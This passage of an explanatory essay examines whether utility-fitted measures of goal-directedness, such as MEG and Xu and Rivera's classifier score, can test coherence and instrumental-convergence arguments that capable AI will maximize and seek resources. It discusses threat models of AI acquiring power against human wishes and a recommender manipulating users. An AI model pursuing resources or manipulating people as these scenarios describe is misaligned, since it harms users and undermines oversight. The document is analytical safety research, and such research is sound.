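# Circularity in testing maximization arguments with utility-fitted measures of goal-directedness

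## The arguments, the rival accounts and the charge of circularity

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts so as to bring about particular outcomes. One way to measure it in an AI system is to compare the system with an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A researcher looks for the utility function that would lead such an agent to make roughly the same choices as the system, then scores the system by how well that function predicts its behaviour. These utility-fitted measures matter outside the laboratory because two well-known arguments for expecting trouble from advanced AI depend on the claim that capable systems will be maximizers. A high score is little or no evidence for that claim if a very different kind of system would have scored as high.

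### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Economists call any list of outcomes with their probabilities a "lottery". A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. A preference ranks one lottery above another. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Suppose someone can either take $40 or toss a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Their utilities are 0 for nothing, 6 for $40 and 10 for $100. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so a maximizer takes the $40 even though the toss pays $50 on average. If the chance of winning were 60 percent, the two options would tie. At 70 percent, the gamble would have an expected utility of 7 and the maximizer would take it.

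An observer who did not know the utilities could infer them from the person's choices. The observer would vary the chance of winning until the person no longer cared which option they got. If that happened at 60 percent, the observer would assign $40 a utility six tenths of the way from that of nothing to that of $100. The scale is arbitrary (0 and 1 would do as well as 0 and 10), and the numbers represent the person's choices rather than amounts of pleasure.

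The backward reading works only for agents whose preferences hang together in a certain way. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, as Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states it, one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
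- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y, as the 60 percent gamble was to $40.

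"Can represent" means only that an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it computed expected utilities. The theorem does not establish what happens inside the agent.

### The coherence argument

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an early statement of the argument, begins with a fair question: why would an artificial intelligence care that a formalism is popular in textbooks? The answer is that departures from it cost the agent something. An agent that breaks the axioms, in the summary that AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) offers, is liable to lose things that it values, the usual illustration being a money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays for a round of swaps that leaves it where it began. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructed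 the full argument without endorsing it. Condensed, it runs:

1. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best by its own lights if it gives outcomes consistent numerical values and maximizes their expected sum. (Maximization enters as a standard of good choice.)
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own lights, since strong pressures will have shaped it to choose well.
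3. So advanced AI will, roughly, maximize expected utility. (Maximization is now a prediction about real machines.)
4. To maximize expected utility is more or less to pursue a goal. (The abstract maximizer is now the goal-seeker that people worry about.)
5. Highly intelligent agents that pursue goals different from ours are dangerous.

Thornley disputes the opening premise, arguing that none of the usually cited theorems implies that an agent must either look like an expected-utility maximizer or be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it does not by itself show that violating those axioms leaves the agent worse off. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, the philosopher Adam Bales disputes three claims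 that would together let us predict the behaviour of future AI: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what maximizers do.

Grace's own conclusion is more modest than the argument she reconstructed, and harder to dismiss. She thinks that incoherence creates an incentive to change, which may act through the agent itself, its makers or competition with more coherent agents. Nobody knows how strong this incentive is. According to AI Impacts, an agent left to itself would respond if it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic losses are large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it, and it can alter its own preferences. Humans have been under this pressure for a very long time and, as Grace points out, still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many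 people violate independence. On her view, capable systems may drift toward maximization, and we have to observe how far a given system has gone. It is therefore more important to have a good measure, one that does not presuppose the answer.

### The instrumental convergence argument

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and open options. A system built to prove theorems and one built to plant trees have nothing in common as to ends, yet both would get further with more money. As an argument about AI it goes:

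1. A capable AI will have some final goal and will choose whatever does most to advance it. (Maximization enters as an assumption.)
2. For a wide range of final goals, more resources and more open options let an agent achieve more.
3. A capable AI will see this and acquire them whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, however small the gain. (Maximization again: the agent has no point at which it has enough.)
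4. So capable AIs with very different goals will tend to seek resources and open options, including ones that people would rather keep.

The premise about what resources can do is a claim about the world, and it would hold even if no maximizer ever existed. A weaker conclusion also holds without maximization, because an agent that wants only a hundred trees still needs land for them. Maximization adds an open-ended desire for more. Formal work has tended to assume this desire from the start. For example, the online forum post *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* notes that a technical paper on convergent goals gives its agents a utility function over possible states of the universe, and asks what justifies such a broad comparison.

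People often conflate the two arguments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher replying to Grace, described a chain of reasoning he used to hear often: superintelligent agents will follow principles of rationality, so they will satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so we can model them as expected-utility maximizers, so they will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals and kill us all. Shah objects that this works only if one already assumes that the agent cares about things, and about fairly simple things. Grace largely agreed. She distinguished weakly having goals (some drive toward something, at least sometimes) from strongly having them (decisions that maximize expected utility), and argued that the pressure toward coherence moves agents from the weak form to the strong. Neither of them thinks the mathematics shows that an intelligent agent must have goals.

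### Three rival accounts

A rival account is a hypothesis other than expected-utility maximization about what produces a system's choices. Three matter most here, and all are compatible with the system being intelligent.

A satisficer accepts an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. Herbert Simon (1955) proposed this kind of agent in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* because he saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the computations that classical theory ascribes to them. In his example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that reaches this figure, which Simon calls an aspiration level. The level can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Satisficing can also take far less computation. Simon estimated that searching for a merely good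 move in two middle-game chess positions cut some 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than a hundred.

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige, for example, may have no common scale for weighing them. A slightly higher salary for one job would settle the choice for a person who was exactly indifferent, but it need not settle it for someone who has no ranking. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory for such agents, parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Aumann thought completeness perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) showed that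 a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, given the remaining standard axioms and a technical condition on the prizes. The agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every function in the set does, and it has no ranking where the functions disagree.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, began as an account of human values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, retells an example in which a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward, and the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, gain weight in similar situations later. Enough such events leave a bundle of influences with no single utility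 function behind them. *Shard Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises the possibility that the same is true of AI, since developers often train it with reinforcement learning too. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) asked whether superhuman AI will coherently optimize one utility function or act on a jumble of desires that different situations set off. The theory has so far been stated only in words, which makes it harder to test than the other two accounts.

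The rival accounts can overlap. Simon allowed for pay-offs whose components have no common scale and gave his agent a separate aspiration level for each component, so the agent satisfices with incomplete preferences.

### The charge

The charge of circularity is that if a researcher builds a score by fitting a maximizer to a system's choices, and then calls any system that fits well a maximizer, a high score may be no evidence against the rival accounts.

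Simon's seller shows how this could happen. He refuses $12,000, refuses $14,000 and accepts $16,000. Someone fitting a utility function to this record can assign 1 to a sale at $15,000 or more and 0 to anything else, and subtract a little for each day of waiting. As long as a good offer is reasonably likely to come soon, a maximizer with that function makes exactly the seller's choices, so the function fits perfectly. Suppose a second seller wants as much money as possible. Simon showed in an appendix that if this seller knows the odds of future offers, he should set each day's acceptance price equal to what he can expect to get by waiting. If that price is $15,000 on the days in question, the two sellers' records are identical. But only the second seller would look for richer buyers after a firm offer of $16,000, and the instrumental convergence argument is about that difference.

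The other rival accounts may raise a similar problem. A person who must pick between two unranked jobs will pick one, and the record will look like that of any other choice. A system made of shards, if observed in only one kind of situation, may show only the shard active there.

The difficulty is a matter of degree. Suppose a maximizer would score above some threshold with probability 0.95 and a satisficer with probability 0.90. A score above the threshold then multiplies the odds in favour of the maximizer by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If the satisficer's probability were 0.10, the same score would multiply the odds by 9.5. A test's discriminating power is how likely it is to give a different result when a rival account is true, and even a very close fit does not reveal it.

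Part of the circularity charge is about what "coherent maximizer" means. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who replied to Grace, argued that we lack an explanation of what the term means for a real agent, since a definition based on behaviour alone would include every agent (any behaviour maximizes some function). He compared expected utility to the "health points" of video games, which are easy to prove theorems about but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that good triage must use something like health points would still be a real advance in medicine. Grace tries to avoid the problem with behavioural definitions by saying that coherence also depends on internal preferences and beliefs. For example, two couples sitting in parked cars may look the same from the street when one is content to stay and the other is deadlocked over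 where to go, but only one car is likely to drive off later. That seems right, but she concedes that it is unclear what inside a machine should count as a preference. In any case, a score computed from choices alone would be the same for both cars.

A utility-fitted measure can still be used without circularity. An argument begs the question when it relies on its conclusion as a premise, so that no result could have counted against that conclusion. Scientific measurements ordinarily rely on theory, and a measure is called theory-laden when its construction or reading depends on one. A doctor who checks for a fever with a mercury thermometer relies on the theory that mercury expands steadily with heat, but the patient's temperature may still turn out to be normal. The doctor would go wrong only by offering the thermometer's own readings as proof that mercury expands steadily, because uneven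 expansion would have distorted the scale and the readings in the same way.

Whether using a score is circular depends on what it is used to show. A developer can fit utility functions to two versions of a model to learn which is easier to predict, without assuming anything about whether either is a maximizer. Someone who takes the higher score as proof that the model has become a maximizer, and will therefore seek power, also needs to show what a satisficer, an agent with unranked options or a bundle of shards would have scored on the same questions.

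## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

The claim that a system maximizes expected utility can be tested only if someone limits what the utility function may be about. Without such a limit, some utility function would fit any possible record of the system's behavior, so a good fit is not evidence for the claim. Economists argued over this problem in the 1980s, and AI researchers later encountered it too.

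### A utility function for any behaviour

A system's policy is the full list of what it would do after every possible history of the world. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), shows how to describe any policy as that of a perfect maximizer. Write h for the history so far and a for an action that the system could take next, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not.

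The system then earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. A policy that departs from the system's policy earns 0 at the step where it departs. An observer who has only a record of what happened can use a cruder version, which assigns 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to all others.

Picture a robot whose motors run on random numbers, so that it lies on the floor and twitches. Once the twitching is over, an observer can write down a utility function that the robot maximized perfectly. The function gives no hint of the next twitch, though, and the robot will do nothing to protect its power supply. (A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would be another matter, since it would have a reason to keep itself running.)

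The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not rule out this trick. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, as Shah points out, and an observer who knows exactly what follows from each action sees no lotteries. The axioms then require only that preferences over outcomes be transitive, which an observer can satisfy by ranking the actual history first.

Shah said in later discussion that coherence arguments do not imply danger unless one adds assumptions about the world or about which utility functions to allow. He was not arguing that AI is safe, and he thought people would probably build goal-directed systems.

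### What the replies add

Grace accepts the construction but thinks Shah draws too much from it, because he argues about what is logically possible when the question is what is likely. Coherence can make some behaviour more probable without making any impossible.

A system can also be in conflict without showing it, like the deadlocked couple in the parked car. Another of her examples is a digital assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it had at $5. If the assistant really wants its owner to have both a gym and money, but weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it, or whoever built it, has a reason to change how it chooses. This is so even though an observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this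 series of purchases.

Grace also guesses at the direction of such changes. She suggests that an agent that hasn't settled whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue. It would then waste less, and so push harder toward its existing goals. These are only hypotheses, as she says. Observations could bear on them, but only by comparing systems before and after the pressure had acted, because a single record of choices contains no trace of it.

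Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah had been criticizing, attributes the pressure to training. He argues that developers who use reinforcement learning score a system on outcomes, so a system that preferred histories full of pointless circles would score poorly, and training would remove the preference. Another participant in the discussion replied that this assumes the system cares about outcomes at all, which the theorems do not establish. The assumption may well be true of systems that developers train to get results, but it is then a fact about their training that someone has to check.

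Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reads Yudkowsky's argument as a conditional claim that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. On this reading, Shah refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. The reading also creates a problem for utility-fitted measures, because inferring goals from a good fit assumes the converse of the conditional. Kosoy concedes that even the conditional tells us little unless we restrict the utility function, and she wants researchers to look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

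Ngo's complaint about the meaning of "coherent maximizer" is harder to answer. Grace suggests that whether a feature inside an agent counts as a preference depends on something like whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replies that this again defines preferences by behaviour, which leaves them open to Shah's construction. He says he does not know what it means to claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become a maximizer, though he does not think the claim is false.

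He seems right that Grace's definition is behavioural, but it would still exclude the twitching robot, which favours no outcome across a range of circumstances. Another researcher in the exchange similarly proposed using what we know about cognition to narrow the permitted utility functions, since a function that encodes one exact trajectory hardly looks like a goal. Ngo was doubtful because symbolic AI had tried to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms in earlier decades and had failed badly.

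One could also allow every utility function and ask whether "maximizer" is a compact description of the system. A short program can predict the robot's behavior by printing "it twitches again" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then searched for the action that best served the robot's supposed utility function would be much longer and would predict no better. This test excludes the robot, but it can fail if compactness is judged relative to a particular observer. Shah remarked that many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the machines had goals because they lack a better model, and that they have no need to fear a takeover by laptops. The measure of compactness must therefore not depend on who is describing the system.

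### The economists' dispute

Economists commonly explain behaviour by assuming that consumers maximize utility and firms maximize profit. Critics, including Simon, objected that people often don't. Lawrence Boland replied in 1981 that such criticism is futile, and his book *Principles of economics* (1992) restates the argument. He takes the hypothesis to be that every decision-maker maximizes something. Nobody can verify this, because there are always more decision-makers to check, and a critic who offered a consumer as a counterexample would have to show that the consumer maximizes no quantity at all, however odd. Boland thought the hypothesis could still be false, and so was not true by definition, but that economists have put it beyond question by starting every explanation from it.

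According to *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999), Bruce Caldwell replied in 1983 that he agreed the hypothesis is untestable, but because it does not specify what people maximize, which was a different reason. It is like claiming that everyone maximizes "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. Caldwell added that inconsistent choices would not conclusively refute the hypothesis, since the person might have changed their preferences or learned something between choices.

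*Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) uses a simple case to show that Boland's logic does not hold in general. The hypothesis is that for every consumer there is a utility function that represents the consumer's preferences. Suppose someone strictly prefers A to B, likes B at least as much as C, and likes C at least as much as A. A utility function V representing these preferences would need V(A) > V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A), which makes V(A) greater than itself. This is impossible, so a critic can rule out every utility function without checking each one.

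Mongin also discusses a pair of statements that show where the emptiness comes from. The first, which he takes from Simon, is that there is a number k such that y = kx in every observation. Two observations with different ratios refute it. The second is that for every observation there is a number k such that y = kx. As long as x is never zero, no data could refute this, because k may change each time. Similarly, the claim that a system maximizes utility can fail if a single function has to cover all of the system's choices, but not if the researcher may use a new function for each situation.

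Boland conceded in a note that the maximization hypothesis may become refutable once someone specifies what kind of function people maximize. But he maintained elsewhere that he had been discussing how economists use the hypothesis, and that a defender whose function fails can always assert that there is another. Mongin's cycle seems to block that move by ruling out all functions at once, but only if A, B and C were the same options each time, which a defender can deny.

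Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with a guest at a party. He takes an apple from a tray of several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when the tray holds one apple and several oranges. His choices are inconsistent if the options are described only as "apple" and "orange". But if he thinks it rude to take the last apple, then "take one of several apples" and "take the last apple" are different options, and one ranking accounts for both choices. The example goes back to Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without outside information about what the person values or is trying to do.

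Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that no test can refute maximization alone, at least where the observer does not control the surroundings. Every test also assumes a description of the options, and if the choices look inconsistent, there are infinitely many other descriptions to try. For the same reason, they think no set of consistent choices can verify maximization, because the choices might be inconsistent under another description.

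When a prediction fails, someone can always blame the equipment instead of the hypothesis, and scientists respond by testing the equipment. Some version of this difficulty affects every empirical hypothesis, which takes away much of its force as an objection. Suppose a guest takes an orange instead of the only apple, and a defender of the claim that he prefers apples says he was being polite. We can test that explanation by leaving him alone in a kitchen with one apple and several oranges. If he was being polite, he should now take the apple, and if he still takes an orange, the defender needs another explanation. An AI researcher can run many more such checks than an economist who watches a market, since the same model can answer the same question thousands of times with one detail changed.

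The claim becomes testable if the researcher specifies in advance what the options are, which differences between situations make two options count as different, and how many choices a single utility function has to cover. Changing any of these later creates a new hypothesis, which needs new data. The measures researchers use rely on similar restrictions.

### Four claims to test separately

People who call an AI system a coherent maximizer may be claiming any of four things: that a utility function can represent its choices, that a maximizing process produces them, that the fit improves as systems become more capable, or that the system will seek instrumental goods such as resources and open options. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

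The claim about representation is the weakest, and a stable cycle would count against it. A language model might choose to give a grant to a hospital over a school, a school over a library, and a library over a hospital. Language models often answer with some randomness, so one such cycle would be weak evidence. But if the model gave each of these answers nine times out of ten, regardless of the order in which the options appeared, no single ranking of the three could account for its choices.

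The claim that a maximizing process produces a system's choices means that the system works out what each option would lead to and picks the best. Compare a program that calculates the shortest route between any two addresses in a town with a table that lists the same routes. The same utility function represents both perfectly, and no score computed from their past choices could distinguish them. Suppose a bridge then closes, and the map each system receives shows the closure. If a system still sends drivers to the bridge, that counts against the claim that it calculates routes. When testing a language model, the researcher should first ask it whether the bridge is open, since the model may have missed the closure. A maximizing process also does not guarantee that a utility function can represent the choices, because a system that calculates carelessly might choose A over B, B over C, and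 C over A.

The claim that fit improves with capability is about a trend, so no single system can support or refute it, however well it fits. Grace's pressure toward coherence would lead us to expect this trend, other things being equal. If researchers put the same questions to a series of increasingly capable models, and the later ones fit no better than the earlier ones despite room to improve, that would count against the claim. Studies of language models have looked for such a trend. A rising score would still need interpretation, because a more capable model may simply misread fewer questions.

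The last claim, and the one that matters most for safety, is that the system will seek instrumental goods. The twitching robot shows that this does not follow from being able to represent the system's behavior with a utility function. To test the claim, a researcher could give the system a task it cannot finish in the computing time available, then offer it more time, with no penalty for using it. If the system can explain that more time would help but regularly doesn't take it, then even if a utility function fits its other choices well, it is not behaving as the instrumental convergence argument predicts.

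## Scoring behaviour by how well a maximizer model predicts it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores a system by how well a noisy maximizer predicts its choices. A noisy maximizer tends to choose better options but sometimes makes mistakes. Real systems also make mistakes, so a score that recognized only perfect maximizers would be of little use. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MEG therefore doesn't measure how the system arrives at its choices.

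### Scoring a mouse

A mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right. It can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. To compute its score, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose a decision variable and a target variable. Here the decision is which way the mouse goes, and the target is whether it gets the cheese.
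2. Assign utilities to the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. List the expected utilities that some policy could attain, which here run from −1 (always moving away) to +1. For each one, find the most random policy that attains it.
4. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts the mouse. The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the mouse actually did.
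5. Subtract what uniform random choice would have scored on the same test.

The policies in the third step are the noisy maximizers. They cover every level of competence, so the mouse can be predictable without being good at getting cheese. They are otherwise as random as possible, because any further pattern would be an assumption that the hypothesis about cheese does not require.

In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is:

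MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

π′ ranges over the noisy maximizers for U, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, s is what it observes and n is the number of options it has. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy. Logarithms are natural.

For a single decision, a noisy maximizer chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β is its "rationality parameter". When β is zero, the maximizer chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The noisy maximizer model of the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's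 score is the difference, 0.19.

Other noisy maximizers predict the mouse less well. One that goes toward the cheese 70 percent of the time scores 0.17, and one that does so 90 percent of the time scores 0.15. One that always goes toward the cheese fails completely, because it gives probability zero to something the mouse does a fifth of the time. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

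The score of 0.19 is correct, but a label in the paper can confuse anyone who checks the calculation. The best-predicting policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, but the paper labels it 0.8, which is its probability of approaching the cheese. A policy with an expected utility of 0.8 would approach the cheese nine times in ten.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. At 0.19 per move, each move multiplies the odds by about 1.2 on average, so twenty moves would typically favour the noisy cheese-seeker by nearly 50 to 1. This does not establish that random movement is the right comparison. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, reaching 13.9 for twenty two-way choices, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

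The scale of the utilities does not affect MEG, because MEG refits β each time. Scale does matter in a related method for inferring goals from behaviour, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, if one plugs in a utility function and leaves β fixed at 1. A mouse that always takes the cheese then has an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the same behaviour appears more goal-directed when the utilities are larger.

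### Unknown goals and reversed goals

Often nobody knows what utility function to test. We might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The unknown-utility version of MEG therefore searches a class of utility functions and takes the highest score. In the mouse's case, scale doesn't matter, so there are only three to try: cheese is better than no cheese, worse, or just as good.

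In longer tasks, the noisy maximizer has to take later consequences into account. The algorithm works backward from the last step, computing how much each action is worth to an agent that will go on choosing noisily. It then raises β if the system gets more utility than the noisy maximizer and lowers β if the system gets less. This finds the right score when the utility function is known, because there is only one local maximum. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm must adjust it as well, and can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the highest. The result is then only a lower bound on the true score, and a low value may mean that the search failed.

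A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The attainable utilities include those worse than chance, and a noisy maximizer with a negative β predicts this mouse as well as one with a positive β predicts the mouse that runs towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result because both mice do something unlikely to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice. The sign hardly matters when the utility function is unknown, since minimizing one function is the same as maximizing its negative. But someone who uses the known-utility version to test whether a system is pursuing its assigned task should check the sign of β, because a system that consistently works against the task would also get a high score.

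### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network supplied the utility function over squares.

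The first experiment used policies that acted randomly at a set rate, from 10 to 90 percent, and otherwise chose the best action. With the true reward function, the score fell from 2.4 at 10 percent to 0.20 at 50 percent, and it stayed below 0.01 from 70 percent on. With a fitted utility function, it fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. Both versions of the score therefore fall as randomness increases, which is a minimal requirement for such a measure.

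The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably has to do with the kind of mistake these policies made. A noisy maximizer rarely makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward, whereas the policies were as likely to act randomly next to the cliff as anywhere else. The noisy maximizer for the true reward has to be much noisier everywhere to account for falls off the cliff. A fitted function can avoid this by penalizing falls less. If that is what happened, much of the higher score came from changing the goal to suit the errors.

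In the second experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the task became easier as the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Length of goal region | Score with the true reward function | Score with a fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the scores in the middle column fall because success at a task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when many policies succeed. The decline isn't steady, since the score rises at four squares, but only to half its value at one square. The fitted scores stay high because an optimal agent heads for the nearest part of the goal region, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour very well.

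With a goal region of four squares, the fitted function nearly doubles the score by describing a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for. The experimenters could see this because they had written the reward function. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would have had strong apparent evidence for a goal that nobody gave it. In the top row, the fitted function scores too low instead, at 34.3 against 37.8 for the true function. The best fitted function should score at least as high as the true one if the network can represent the true one.

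### What the score depends on

The choice of target variable matters most. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score relative to its own actions if the class of utility functions is flexible enough to include one like Shah's, which rewards exactly what the policy does. MEG avoids this only if the researcher keeps the system's actions out of the target. The twitching robot would score zero even with its actions as the target, because its motors are random and no model predicts them better than chance. But a robot that replayed a fixed recording of the same twitches would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly think that scoring a language model relative to the text it outputs would give little insight.

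A researcher can also miss the variable that a system pursues, which makes the score misleadingly low. The level of detail matters too, since recording only whether the mouse got the cheese can give a different result from recording how much it ate. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even when MEG gives no evidence of them.

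The score also depends on where the system spends its time. If two delivery robots have identical policies except that one turns left at the front door and spends the day in an empty corridor, their scores may be very different. A researcher also cannot compute MEG from old records alone, because the method requires running other policies in the same environment. In large environments, computing it may not be feasible.

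Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe two cases where behaviour gives no evidence of a goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to be swallowed looks like any other. They doubt that MEG can handle the black hole without further decisions about how to model it. But the definition gives every policy a score of zero in both cases, as long as the utility is the same wherever the mouse goes. As they point out, zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so it isn't evidence that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

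Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and many such goals predict the same moves, as the narrow goal in CliffWorld did. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This does little to undermine MEG, since MacDermott and colleagues offered it as a measure of predictive usefulness, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to cite a high score as proof of what goes on inside a system.

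### Random rewards against random policies

A second kind of score doesn't fit a utility function at all. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, imagine two ways of producing a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random (a utility function that pays out step by step) and take a policy that is optimal for it. The other is to draw the policy itself at random. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities:

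G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the room next door. It has four possible policies, so each has a probability of 1/4 if we draw a policy at random. If we instead give each room a random reward, one room will have the higher reward, and the optimal policy is to go there and stay. Each of the two policies that settle in one particular room is therefore optimal with probability 1/2, and scores 2. Pacing back and forth forever scores 0, and so does staying in whichever room the robot is already in, although a robot that found both rooms good enough would stay where it was.

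This result depends on attaching the rewards to rooms, so this measure also requires someone to decide what a goal may be about. If the rewards were attached to moves instead, some reward functions would reward pacing, which would then score above 0.

Any environment larger than two rooms has far too many reward functions to go through, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio. They generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from random rewards, its score is p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule, so a probability of 0.8 becomes a score of 4. They also count policies that are nearly optimal, since no real agent is perfect.

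A convoluted reward function can account for very odd behaviour. The sparse-reward version therefore uses sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, giving a random reward to only a few states or transitions and almost nothing to the rest. Policies that are optimal for sparse rewards should also tend to look further ahead, because the agent may have to take many steps that earn almost nothing before it reaches a reward.

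Xu and Rivera first tested the idea in 10,000 tiny environments with ten states each, where the agent could always choose to stay put. The classifier could separate optimal from random policies, and the most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Optimal policies stayed less often and reached states with more exits. Earlier work had associated both features with power-seeking, which Xu and Rivera count in favour of their score. But they had computed these optimal policies themselves, so the result describes optimal policies in such environments and leaves open whether trained systems resemble them. When the environments had a less regular structure, 10,000 random reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies, so the method had little information to use.

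Tests in a larger environment went less well, and Xu and Rivera describe them as inconclusive. In Taxi, a standard simulation in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger, the classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then spoiled some competent policies by changing 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the cab got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the spoiled policies about as highly as the originals. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers had learned to detect how often a policy stays in one place.

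They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (roughly, a word or part of a word), and others from one random token per sequence. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two groups apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. The groups did differ in how they were trained, but that is very different from having different goals.

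### Agents and devices

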